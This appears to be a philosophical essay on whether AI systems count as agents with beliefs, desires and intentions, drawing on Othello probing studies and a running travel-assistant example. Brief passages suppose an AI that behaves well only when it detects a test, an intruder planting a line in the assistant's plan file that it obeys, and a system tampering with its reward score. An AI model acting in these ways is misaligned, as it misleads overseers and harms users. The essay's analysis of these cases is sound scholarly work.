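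Researchers also disagree about what the chatbot's dependence on prompts implies. Barandiaran and Almendros take it as evidence that the chatbot isn't the source of what it does. List compares a system that acts only when prompted to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year, and thinks such a system may still be an agent while it is running. The two mental-state lists don't settle whether the chatbot is an agent, because researchers disagree about whether anything in a language model functions as a belief or a desire.

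**Language-model agent.** The agent's tools and notes don't change Barandiaran and Almendros's verdict, but they make it a better candidate for Long and colleagues, who think such systems have a realistic chance of becoming intentional agents soon. They also bring it closer to meeting the conditions in Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's model. Coscientist, a 2023 system that ran on GPT-4, could take a request for a chemical reaction, look up the conditions, calculate quantities and operate laboratory equipment. But its set of tools was fixed and it returned to its initial state after each experiment, so it had neither an adaptive repertoire nor a lasting history.

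The other system was a simulated town in which each character ran on a language model and kept a growing store of memories. The developers prompted one character to organise a Valentine's party. She invited others, and some of them changed their plans for the day and invited more. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these characters were arguably agents inside the simulation, although the developers compared them to animated Disney characters. They suggest that a system could be a real artificial agent if it combined the characters' memory with Coscientist's tools and could adapt those tools.

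The system in the table's example has some history in its notes, so its classification depends largely on whether it forms new goals. It acquires subgoals when it breaks an assigned task into steps, but these may disappear when the task is done. Voyager, a system that played Minecraft, came closer to what the capuchin does because it set itself new challenges and saved the programs it wrote to meet them.

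Much of the disagreement in the table is about which conditions agency requires and what they mean, rather than how the machines work. Floridi could agree with Barandiaran and Almendros on every technical fact about ChatGPT and still disagree with them about whether it is an agent. Anyone running a test should therefore choose a list and define each condition before examining the machine.

### Agency as a way of predicting behaviour

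In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. In the *physical stance*, one works from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as with a rock sliding down a slope. In the *design stance*, one assumes it will do what it was made to do, as with an alarm clock. In the *intentional stance*, one treats it as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts it will act accordingly. For example, someone playing against a chess computer can't trace its calculations, but she can look for the best move and expect the computer to play it.

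Dennett counts anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance as an intentional system, and he holds that there is no further fact about whether it really has beliefs and desires. Applied to agency, this gives *instrumentalism*, the view that a system is an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well. *Realism*, by contrast, is the view that being an agent depends on having certain internal states. Dennett didn't accept just any interpretation, because he held that the patterns the stance picks out are really in the behaviour.

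Dennett uses the lectern in a lecture hall to address the worry that everything would meet this condition. Someone could correctly predict that the lectern won't move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. But everyone already knew it wouldn't move, so ascribing a belief and a desire to it gains nothing.

The thermostat is a harder case. Someone who says it "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer can predict that the heating will come on without knowing how the device works. But this allows few predictions, and someone could make the same ones by assuming that the thermostat works as designed. Dennett was willing to treat it as a very simple intentional system. He imagined giving it more sensors and more ways to respond, and thought there would be no particular moment at which it began to have real beliefs.

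List thinks the intentional stance provides evidence of agency but doesn't define it. A driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but having one isn't the same as being able to drive. Similarly, if the best explanation of a system treats it as an agent, that is a reason to think it is one.

Realists can also appeal to how a system is designed. Suppose an engineer builds a delivery robot with a map, a stored destination and a routine for choosing routes. She knows what it will pursue before she switches it on. Nobody has yet predicted its behaviour by treating it as an agent, so the success of such predictions can't be what makes it true that the robot has that goal. List makes the related point that developers who want to be able to explain their systems have reason to design them with stable states that work like beliefs and goals.

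An instrumentalist could answer that the engineer's knowledge of the goal is knowledge of how the robot *would* behave. If she had stored the destination in memory that the rest of the program never reads, it would just be a string of characters. So the argument shows that a system can have a goal before anyone observes it, but not that it can have a goal that makes no difference to how it is disposed to behave. The argument is also least useful for the systems in dispute. Developers can write a target into a thermostat or a chess program, but they don't write goals into a language model this way. They choose what to reward in training and have to find out afterwards what states the training produced.

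Realism has a practical advantage when a system faces a new situation. Suppose an AI system has acted in its users' interests in every test. It might have the goal of serving them, or it might be responding to signs that it is being tested. Both hypotheses fit the behaviour so far, but they predict different behaviour once the signs are gone. An instrumentalist can wait to see which hypothesis predicts better, but anyone who needs to know beforehand how the system will behave has a reason to look inside it.

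### Degrees and thresholds

The philosophers Symons and Abumusab (2024) object to any list that sorts things into agents and non-agents. They think such thresholds make it harder to understand how language models affect society, and that it is more useful to study agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions. Wissuchek and Zschech also treat agency as a spectrum. They contrast GitHub Copilot, which follows a programmer's work and suggests or changes code as it goes, with an analytical tool that runs only when someone starts it. Putting both in the same category would hide a difference that matters when deciding how closely to supervise them. Longin similarly objects that narrow theories of agency exclude every AI system and broad ones include them all, so he proposes a scale with levels in between.

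Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil agree that the usual thresholds fit humans too closely, but they want to keep a threshold because people treat agents differently from other things. Their example is someone who stops leaving mugs on tables because her cat likes pushing things off them. This doesn't show much, since the owner of a robot vacuum also learns to pick cables up off the floor, whether or not she thinks it is an agent. They are more convincing when they point out that people only rely on machines, and keep fail-safes in place, whereas they trust one another with responsibilities. Someone eventually has to decide whether to remove a particular fail-safe.

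Decisions like this need a threshold even if agency itself comes in degrees. Drivers become impaired gradually as their blood alcohol rises, but police have to decide whether to arrest them, so the law sets a limit. A threshold for agency could work the same way, and different decisions might call for different thresholds. If agency has several dimensions, setting a threshold also means deciding how much each dimension matters. A system that learns quickly but waits for prompts doesn't have more or less agency overall than one that runs unprompted for days but never learns, until someone decides how to weigh learning against initiative.

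Agency could come in degrees and still require intention. Wealth comes in degrees, but someone who owns nothing has none. Similarly, some agents could have more agency than others even if nothing without intentions has any.

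## Decide which system is being tested

Suppose a woman asks an AI travel assistant to get her to a conference in Lisbon that starts on 12 May, for under €600. The assistant is a language model run in a loop. On the first run, the model writes a short plan to a file: fly out on 11 May, take a hotel within walking distance of the venue, and enter both bookings in her calendar. An ordinary program then runs the model once for each step. Each time, the program gives the model only her request, the file and the latest search result, and discards everything else from the previous run.

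Halfway through, does the AI intend to book a hotel? That depends on what "the AI" refers to, and there are at least six candidates:

| What "the AI" could mean | Where a belief, desire or intention could be stored | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | The weights, which are the numbers that training sets | Until the developer retrains or deletes the network |
| One run of the network | Temporary values that the network computes as it processes text | From a fraction of a second to the end of the run |
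| The character it writes as | The text so far, and temporary values that represent the character | As long as the writing stays in character |
| The chatbot in a conversation | The text of the conversation, and temporary values computed from it | Until the conversation ends |
| The network with its tools and memory | Files and databases, as well as all of the above | Until something deletes or overwrites the file |
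| Many copies working together | Shared files, messages, and rules for combining the copies' answers | As long as the records and rules remain, even if individual copies stop |

In a footnote to *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) notes that someone who asks whether GPT-4 has beliefs and desires might mean the abstract model, a physical copy of it on a server, or a short-lived activation of that copy in one chat. He rejects the abstract model because abstract things don't cause anything. He chooses the physical copy, but allows that there may be a case for treating the activation in each chat as a separate system.

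### The network and its runs

The weights could store something like beliefs about the world, such as that Lisbon has an airport, and perhaps something like a standing desire to help whoever is asking. But they don't contain the decision that this woman will fly on 11 May, because they don't change while the assistant works. The same weights may also be serving thousands of other people at that moment, some of whom want to go elsewhere.

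The stored network's weights are exactly the same after a run as before it, so any intention that forms during the run must be somewhere else. In this respect the network is unlike a sleeping person, who still has the capacity to form intentions. When she wakes up and makes a plan, she is different afterwards because she now has the plan.

The hardware is also a poor choice of system to test. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that successive steps of one conversation may run on servers in different states, while each server handles many other conversations at once. They therefore pick out what they call a virtual instance, the network's processing of a single conversation, whichever servers it runs on.

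Within a run, the network computes temporary values, called activations, for each token and caches some of them to use when predicting later tokens. Beckmann and Butlin give the example of Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards. When it predicts the token after the 101st, it can draw on 100 earlier positions through 8 channels in each of 80 layers, for a total of 64,000 links, each carrying 128 numbers.

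Beckmann and Butlin think these links can carry something like an intention. In their main example, a model writing a rhyming couplet seems to plan to end the second line with "rabbit" before it writes any of that line. Suppose a different model took over after the words "His hunger". It would receive the words but couldn't use the first model's cache, so it might well end the line with "habit" instead. If the same model took over on another server, it would reprocess the text and rebuild almost the same cache, probably including the plan to write "rabbit".

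A single run of the travel assistant might choose a hotel and keep to that choice until it has written the booking request, which would count as a decision. But the program discards the cache before the next step. Without the file, a new run would have only the woman's request and a page of search results, and it might book a room from 12 May although her flight lands the evening before. A run might therefore pass if the condition requires only decisions, but the network and its separate runs fail if it requires plan-states, which last over time and constrain later choices.

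### The character and the conversation

The assistant also writes as a character, in this case a polite and careful travel agent. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives one reason to take such characters seriously. Language models learn mostly from text written by people with beliefs and aims, and Andreas argued that a network can predict this text better if it infers what sort of person wrote it.

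Andreas illustrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of propositions, others believed a different set, and a third group believed everything in both, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 documents, each containing ten propositions from a single author, and trained a small network on them without author labels. When the network wrote new documents, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second, and the rest fitted only the third. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state after five tokens. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first kind of author, the network produced that author's propositions 89% of the time.

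This network contradicted itself from one document to the next, so Andreas denied that the network as a whole was an agent with something to communicate. He attributed beliefs only to the individual authors it was modelling. His network was tiny, and developers now train much larger ones to write as one helpful assistant, which gives a current chatbot a steadier character. But the same network can still write as many other characters. Murray Shanahan describes language models as role-playing "a whole distribution of characters" at once.

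Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on where a character is stored during a conversation. They took a long exchange in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into talking as if it were conscious, and altered the cached values for the model's own earlier words without changing the words themselves. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times with the original cache and a "language model" all ten times with the altered one. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that the text alone doesn't determine the character. The travel assistant's cache doesn't survive from step to step, so each run has to reconstruct the character from the text it is given.

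It is disputed whether the character really intends anything. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the companion who seems to be present throughout a conversation is an illusion, because each step is a separate event, possibly in a different data centre, connected to the others only by the written record. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the character exists in the exchange between the user and the model, not inside the machinery, where Birch looks for it. On their view, a change of server doesn't matter, just as it doesn't matter in *The Princess Bride* that several men in turn are the Dread Pirate Roberts.

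Keeling and Street test this idea on a game of Dungeons and Dragons, in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the queen's outbursts by thinking about what the queen wants. But he can do just as well by thinking about what Roberta wants and how she understands the part, which also lets him predict what she does when they stop playing to argue about the rules. He therefore doesn't need to suppose that the queen has a mind as well. Keeling and Street think a chatbot is different because the network that produces the character, unlike Roberta, has no coherent psychology of its own, so the best predictions come from ascribing mental states to the character.

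Their argument relies on instrumentalism, and a realist would still want to find internal states that cause the behavior. It also relies on the claim that the network has no psychology of its own. If a network had stable goals and wrote as a helpful assistant because that served those goals, it would be like Roberta, and someone who studied only the assistant's apparent intentions would be studying the wrong system.

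Still, the travel agent differs from a character in a novel in at least one way. When the travel agent writes a booking request, the program sends it to a real hotel.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein direct questions about representation, such as whether anything inside stands for Lisbon, mainly at the network, and questions about dispositions to act mainly at the chatbot. This makes sense because the network only assigns probabilities and needs a program around it to produce a reply or make a booking. The paper doesn't treat the division as strict, since the chatbot is built on the network. Still, evidence of a map of Europe in the network's activations would bear on whether the chatbot has beliefs but leave open whether it has any goals.

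Even "the chatbot in this conversation" can be ambiguous, because some products switch between networks partway through. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity that belongs to the conversation's thread of memory. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he counts one such entity even when the network changes, whereas they count two because the second network can't take over the first one's cache. For the intention condition, where the plan was stored matters more than the number of entities. The second network could keep following the plan if the first had written "fly on 11 May" in the conversation, but the plan might be lost if the first had settled on the date without writing it down.

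### A plan in a file

The travel assistant does have a written plan. Suppose the hotel search finds a much cheaper room, available only from 13 May. A new run reads in the file that the flight is on 11 May, so it rejects the room. The file specifies a hotel within walking distance of the venue but doesn't give the venue's address, so the network looks that up first. If the flight had sold out, the network would have changed the date in the file, and later runs would have used the new date.

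The network and the file together filter options, look for means and resist reconsideration, as Bratman says intentions do. The whole assistant passes the plan-state condition even though the network alone, with the same weights, does not.

The file couldn't do this by itself either. A simple script that read the same file and carried out each line would keep to 11 May, but it couldn't find the venue, and if the flight sold out it would stop or try to buy the ticket again. The file preserves the plan, and the network fills in the details and revises it.

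It is less clear that the plan belongs to the assistant. If a woman writes "dentist, Tuesday at three" in her diary, most people would say that the intention is in her head and the diary only reminds her of it. But some people depend on their notes much more heavily. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so its contents can count among his beliefs.

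If that is right about beliefs, there is no obvious reason it couldn't also be right about intentions. In some ways the assistant is even more closely tied to its file than Otto is to his notebook. It wrote the plan in that file and can't take a step without reading it, whereas Otto could leave his notebook behind.

The best reply is that a note can be advice. A man with amnesia might find "meet Ann at six" in his own handwriting and wonder whether he still ought to go. If he decides afresh each time he finds the note, he has a useful record, but no intention has lasted from the morning to the evening. The assistant might likewise compare all the dates again on each run, treat the file as one consideration among several, and choose 11 May because it is the best day. The plan would then have little influence on the choice, and a slightly better offer would change it. If the assistant instead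 keeps to 11 May unless something goes wrong, the file functions as an intention.

Who wrote the plan matters as well. If the woman had typed it herself, the assistant would be carrying out her instructions. It could still form its own intentions about how to follow them, but she would have chosen the date. If an intruder adds a line telling the assistant to book first class, and it does, the assistant may now have a plan that it never decided on. The rest of the file may still be the assistant's own. If someone planted a false memory in Otto's head, we wouldn't conclude that his other memories belonged to someone else.

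It is reasonable to say that the plan belongs to the assistant if the assistant wrote it, relies on it at every step and treats it as settled. Someone who thinks that a mind can't include anything outside the network can reject this. But they would be denying that the network has the plan, and the woman's trip depends on what the whole assistant does.

### Many copies

Suppose the company runs three copies of the network on each trip and lets them vote. Their votes can differ because each copy may receive different search results and the program picks tokens partly at random. The rule is to book if the flight arrives in time and the hotel is within budget.

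| | Does the flight arrive in time? | Is the hotel within budget? | Should we book? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Copy 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each copy is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for booking, and a different majority votes against booking. This is a version of what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls the discursive dilemma. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, he argues that any group that professes purposes will face it and will have to make its judgements consistent at the level of the group. The three copies could do so by voting only on the first two questions and letting the answers settle the third. The group would then book the trip, although two of its three members think it shouldn't.

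List's *Group agency and social ontology* summarises the book in which he and Pettit develop this idea. They hold that good social science often has to ascribe attitudes such as beliefs and desires to groups as well as to their members, though group agency still depends on individuals. A group can therefore be an agent while its members disagree, provided that it has beliefs and desires and acts on them, which are List's general conditions for agency. Its attitudes are its own to the extent that they can't simply be inferred from the members' attitudes, as with the vote to book.

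Members of a group can cooperate without the group itself being an agent. Suppose several strangers on a beach see a child in trouble in the water and form a human chain to reach her. They share a goal and carry out a plan together, but the group has no way to form a view about anything else or to take up a new goal once the child is safe. Likewise, three copies of an AI system that pass each other search results are cooperating, but they may have no judgements or plans as a group.

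In his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler pictured very advanced AI as a large set of specialised services. He thought it a mistake to assume that one can, should or must model a system of rational AI agents as a single agent. He argued that there is no standard way to add up what different agents want, and that some of them may be competing or have the job of criticising each other's proposals. For example, one agent might suggest hotels while another looks for reasons to reject them.

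Drexler is right that nobody has to treat such a system as one agent, as the people on the beach show, but his reasons don't rule out treating it as one. A state can sign a treaty and keep to it even though its government and opposition spend much of their time attacking each other's proposals. List and Pettit agree that adding up the members' preferences is hard, and they take this as a reason to think that a group can have attitudes of its own. In a heading in his report, Drexler also denies only that a system of AI services is equivalent to "a utility maximizing agent", meaning one that always chooses whatever best satisfies a single consistent ranking of outcomes. People are agents even though they often fail to do that.

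Whether the copies form an agent therefore depends on how the company has organised them. If they vote, record the result and act on it even when most of them judged otherwise, the group has something like an intention. If one copy buys a ticket for 11 May, another books a hotel from 12 May, and nothing in the system reconciles the two bookings, individual copies may have made decisions, but the group has no plan for the trip.

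## Check for beliefs and desires

The argument against machine agency is about a system that has beliefs and desires but no intentions. A system that lacks beliefs or desires fails the test earlier, so there is no need to check whether it forms intentions.

### Five conditions on representation

A belief has to represent something, since otherwise it couldn't be true or false. Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state a representation. Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from the competing theories and argue that language models meet them all:

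- *Information*: the system's internal states carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire.
- *Causal power*: these states affect what the system does.
- *Reasoning*: they affect it in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
- *Structure*: relations between the states mirror relations between the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.
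- *Selection*: the states carry this information because a process like natural selection favoured their doing so.

Their main example for information and causal power is an experiment on the board game Othello.

### The Othello experiment

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A person given only a list of past moves would have to work out which discs had changed colour before they could tell which moves were now legal.

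Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They gave it each game only as a list of squares, without the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29%. The error rate was still only 0.02% when they left out of the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so the model hadn't simply memorised the games.

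They then used probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a separate, much smaller program trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. The researchers recorded the activations after each move and paired them with the true state of each square (black, white or empty). They trained the probes on 80% of these pairs and tested them on the rest. The probes' only input was the activations, so if they predicted the squares correctly, the activations must have carried that information.

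The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time. Always guessing "empty" would have been wrong 47% of the time, and similar probes on an untrained network were wrong 26.2% of the time. Even an untrained network's activations preserve some trace of the moves, and a probe might compute the board from that trace. If the probes had computed the board entirely by themselves, they should have done about as well on the untrained network.

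But a network can contain information that it never uses. To test whether this information affected the network's predictions, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one square had changed, and then let the network finish its calculation. Its predictions nearly matched the legal moves on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

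The successful probes were nonlinear, so they could do some calculation of their own. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, this meant that the probe, not the network, might have been computing the board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg addressed the problem by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The error rate of linear probes then fell below 10%, according to Yuan and Søgaard's *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). A recent recheck, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), also finds that the evidence for a model of the board is strongest with these labels.

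However, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2024 analysis suggesting that the network gets from the board to a move using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) similarly concludes that the network relies on heuristics rather than the state of the board when it learns new tasks. So the network may represent the board accurately but use that representation piecemeal, which would be weaker evidence of reasoning.

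### Reasoning, structure and selection

Goldstein and Levinstein agree that Othello is limited evidence of reasoning about the world, because its rules, much like a grammar, permit some sequences and forbid others. They also describe a small network that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first it memorised the sums it was trained on and got new ones wrong. Later in training it learned a general method, equivalent to moving round a circle, and got new sums right too.

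Their evidence for structure includes a 2022 experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 grids of 0s containing a single 1, each labeled with the 1's location. After seeing examples from only some directions, such as north and east, GPT-3 could label the others correctly. It could do this even when the researchers rotated the grids so that the labels no longer had their usual meanings. This suggests that it had learned how the directions relate to one another and wasn't just repeating phrases from its training text.

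The selection condition comes from theories that explain representation by its history. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects. On these theories, the state represents such objects because evolution favoured it for helping toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein think training is similar enough to evolution, because it favours weights that reduce errors in predicting text. One might object that training selects only for states that represent text. They answer that representing the world can help a network predict text about it, as when it has to continue a passage from a physics textbook.

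These findings come from several different networks, so they are stronger evidence that language models can meet the conditions than that any single model meets all five. However, some models that learned "A is B" couldn't infer "B is A", and models of about GPT-4o's quality failed simple variants of a logic puzzle about what other people know.

A system can represent something without believing it. A network continuing a detective story might represent the detective as living in London without treating this as true. Some researchers claim to have found an internal distinction between true and false statements in language models, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that these studies are flawed. The evidence that language models represent the world is therefore stronger than the evidence that they have beliefs.

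### Whether a language model wants anything

On one common view, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence that language models have stable dispositions of this kind.

Some of the evidence comes from games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues (2024) had two versions of ChatGPT play this and similar games. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the older version offered more if it had previously been the responder. The newer version's offers didn't change, but it demanded less as the responder if it had previously made the offers.

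Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that the models can use game theory to deal with other players. But the results don't show what the models wanted, because someone who wants money and someone who wants to be fair may both offer more after learning how tempting it is to refuse a low offer. The earlier game may also have changed the later one simply by being in the prompt.

Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of sensitivity to prompts is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have desires. Small changes in wording can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to say that it is pursuing any particular outcome. They suggest two possible replies:

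- **Each conversation contains a different agent.** One wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. This allows desires to differ between conversations, but it doesn't help if the model also switches aims within one conversation for no good reason.
- **A single stable desire explains the different behaviour.** The model might always want to please the user, for example. If so, its behaviour should depend on what the user would like and not on irrelevant details of the wording.

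They propose testing how far a model's strategies in games survive changes to the prompt.

Systems that write and test software provide richer evidence, because they pursue an objective over many steps and try again when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein still have reservations, partly because the user sets the objective. This alone doesn't show that the system lacks a desire, since an employee can want to finish a report because her manager asked for it. Their more persuasive objection is that training, system instructions and user requests may produce competing tendencies with no clear order of priority.

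### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both the behaviour and the internal states of one model, GPT-OSS-20B. On each turn the model received a text grid showing the walls, a goal and its own position, with instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible and to reply with one move. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, and from open spaces to mazes.

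The model chose a best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It always did so on open grids, but its accuracy fell to 66.6% on the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. One would expect this if the model wanted to reach the goal. A fixed habit, such as moving right whenever possible, would have failed when the goal moved.

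In another version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. It might instead have had a weak desire for the key, or a mistaken belief that the key would be needed. These explanations predict similar behaviour here, so the researchers would have to vary the situation further or look inside the model to choose between them.

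They did use probes to look inside the model, though not to answer this question. They reconstructed a map of the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason in writing. On 11×11 grids, a nonlinear probe identified 75.7% of the squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The map placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average, but often got the walls wrong. After the model had reasoned, the probes' overall accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%, while a different decoder predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, up from 42% before the reasoning.

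The reconstructed map could help explain the model's mistakes. Averaged across conditions, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the map, much as someone who misremembers the street plan may walk the wrong way to a station she still wants to reach. But about 87% of all the model's moves fit the real grid, while 82.5% fit the map, so the map can't fully account for what the model was acting on. Arghal and colleagues think the gap may arise because they had to pick single positions for the model and the goal from a blurred map.

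They also tried replacing some of the model's activations with activations from a grid in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer could change the move, but this replaces too much of the model's processing to show which state was responsible. The Othello researchers also edited several layers, but they targeted the network's representation of one square. The grid-world study has no comparable evidence that the model used its map.

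Even an accurate map with the goal marked on it wouldn't be a desire, because a model told to avoid the goal square would also need to know where that square was. Stronger evidence of a desire would be a state that researchers could alter to make the model head for a different square, or keep away from the goal, while its map stayed the same.

### Why a training reward is not a desire

Developers often train AI systems with rewards, which are numbers that score what the system does. The training algorithm changes the system's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This doesn't show that the trained system wants rewards, because the algorithm uses them to change the system from outside, and the finished system can run without receiving any. Similarly, natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more descendants, but people can want food without wanting descendants.

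Training can also reward several possible desires equally. Suppose a developer rewards a system for reaching the goal in a grid, and in every training grid the goal is in the bottom right corner. A system that wanted to reach the goal and one that wanted to reach the corner would earn the same rewards. The developer could tell them apart only by moving the goal or examining their internal states.

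A system could come to want the reward itself. To have this desire, it would have to represent the reward and be disposed to do what it believed would increase it, which might include tampering with the program that records the score. The existence of a reward doesn't show that a system has this desire. Likewise, training penalised the Othello network for wrong predictions, but that doesn't show that the network wants to predict correctly.

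### AlphaZero and general agency

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. Jebari and Lundborg, in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, say it has desires, but not the kind that would make it a general agent, one that can act in many different situations. They are instrumentalists about agency and count even a thermostat as a very specialised agent.

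Jebari and Lundborg call a desire *productive* to the extent that it can direct behaviour in a diverse set of situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because it produces a desire to eat a salad when the rabbit finds one. AlphaZero's desire to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position leads only to desires about moves on that board. If AlphaZero wanted to win chess matches in general, they argue, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

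Their argument that AlphaZero can't become a general agent by itself goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent can get new beliefs by observing the world, but it can get new desires only from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
2. An unproductive desire can't give rise to a more productive one. Wanting a winning position can lead AlphaZero to want to move a pawn, but not to want to make paper clips.
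3. So a specialised system with only unproductive desires can't become a general agent without outside influence, however intelligent it gets.

One critic replied that calling these states desires adds nothing, just as it would for Dennett's lectern. The critic argued that if a robot vacuum cleaner wants to follow its instructions, it is hard to see why a rock doesn't want to behave like a rock. The critic thought the dispute was mainly about words, but it affects this test. A very simple machine may have no desires in the critic's sense, while Jebari and Lundborg would say that it has unproductive ones.

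The critic's more important objection was that training can create desires that don't derive from earlier ones. A system that learns to play StarCraft starts with no desire to win and acquires one as training changes its weights. In a complex enough training environment, it might acquire productive desires the same way, without anyone programming them in.

Jebari and Lundborg could keep their conclusion by counting the training algorithm as an outside influence, but that conclusion would then be little help in predicting what desires training will produce. If the algorithm counts as part of the system instead, the system can acquire new desires by itself, and their first premise is false.

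A language-model agent may not need further training. An instruction to get a woman to Lisbon can lead the travel assistant to compare flights, look up an address and fill in a calendar. If the assistant has acquired a desire to get her there, that desire is much more productive than AlphaZero's, and it came from outside the system, as their argument allows.

### What counts as failing

A system lacks **beliefs** if it has no states that represent its situation and guide its behaviour accordingly. A timer that changes traffic lights every 60 seconds, whatever the traffic, has no beliefs about the traffic. A failed probe is much weaker evidence against belief than a design like the timer's, because a different probe might succeed, as happened with Othello. If a probe finds states that seem to represent the system's situation, but editing them never changes its behaviour, those states probably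 aren't beliefs, though the system may have others.

A system fails on **desire** only if it has no states that favour an outcome and dispose it to bring that outcome about. Investigators can look for such states by blocking the system's usual way of achieving something when it knows of another way that still works. If the system goes on doing exactly what it did before, it probably didn't want that outcome. Investigators can also reword the task without changing its meaning. If the system's apparent aim keeps changing with the wording, there is little reason to attribute any one desire to it. But they would need to try many outcomes and situations before concluding that the system can't desire anything.

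Failing at a task doesn't show that a system lacks the desire to succeed. When Arghal and colleagues hid most of the grid from their model, it walked into known dead ends, and so did the more powerful GPT-5.1. The researchers suspected a lack of skill at such mazes, which is compatible with wanting to reach the goal.

The Othello network arguably has something like beliefs about the board, but the experiments don't show that it favours any outcome. The evidence of desire is stronger for current language-model agents, but still inconclusive. Investigators can look for intentions before settling whether a system has desires, because a system that fails any one necessary condition is not an agent.

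## Look for intentions inside the model

A system's desires can conflict, and an intention settles which of them it will act on. In the preprint *Intention-like representations in language models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams asks whether anything inside a language model plays this role. He explains his answer in an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *Iwan Williams*. He compares human intentions with two kinds of internal state that researchers have already found in language models. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* calls this kind of procedure the "Common-Sense Methodology," in which an investigator lists the typical features of beliefs, desires and intentions, then classifies an internal state by which list it fits.

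### Five marks of intention

Williams uses five marks:

- *Directive function*: the state's job is to change the world, not to describe it. For example, someone who intends to put beer in the fridge should go and buy some.
- *A range of distances in time*: a person can intend to click her fingers now or to retire in thirty years.
- *A range of abstraction*: a dancer may intend an exact sequence of movements, while someone who intends to get a well-paid job has left almost everything open.
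- *Commitment*: the state settles on one option, and it persists unless there is reason to reconsider.
- *Planning*: the state leads to further intentions about means and rules out intentions that conflict with it.

Commitment and planning come from Bratman's account. Williams doesn't offer the five marks as a definition. He suspects intention is a cluster of features that a state can have to different degrees. If so, there may be no definite answer to whether a borderline state is an intention.

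The marks a system needs depend on how one reads the condition that agents must have intentions. If a goal-directing state is enough, the system needs only directive function. If the condition requires a decision, the system must also settle on an option, which is half of commitment. If it requires a plan-state, the system also needs the other half, persistence, along with planning and at least some distance in time. The two ranges matter less, because a creature whose intentions all concerned the next five minutes would still have intentions.

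### Function vectors

Language models often give better results when people show them a few examples of a task. Given the words "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model will usually continue with "down", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. Eric Todd and colleagues looked for the part of the network's activity that carries the task. For each of several tasks, they found a *function vector*, a list of numbers they could extract from the network's activations and add back in elsewhere. When they gave the network only the word "common" and added the vector for opposites, it answered "rare". Other vectors made it translate English into Spanish or name a country's capital.

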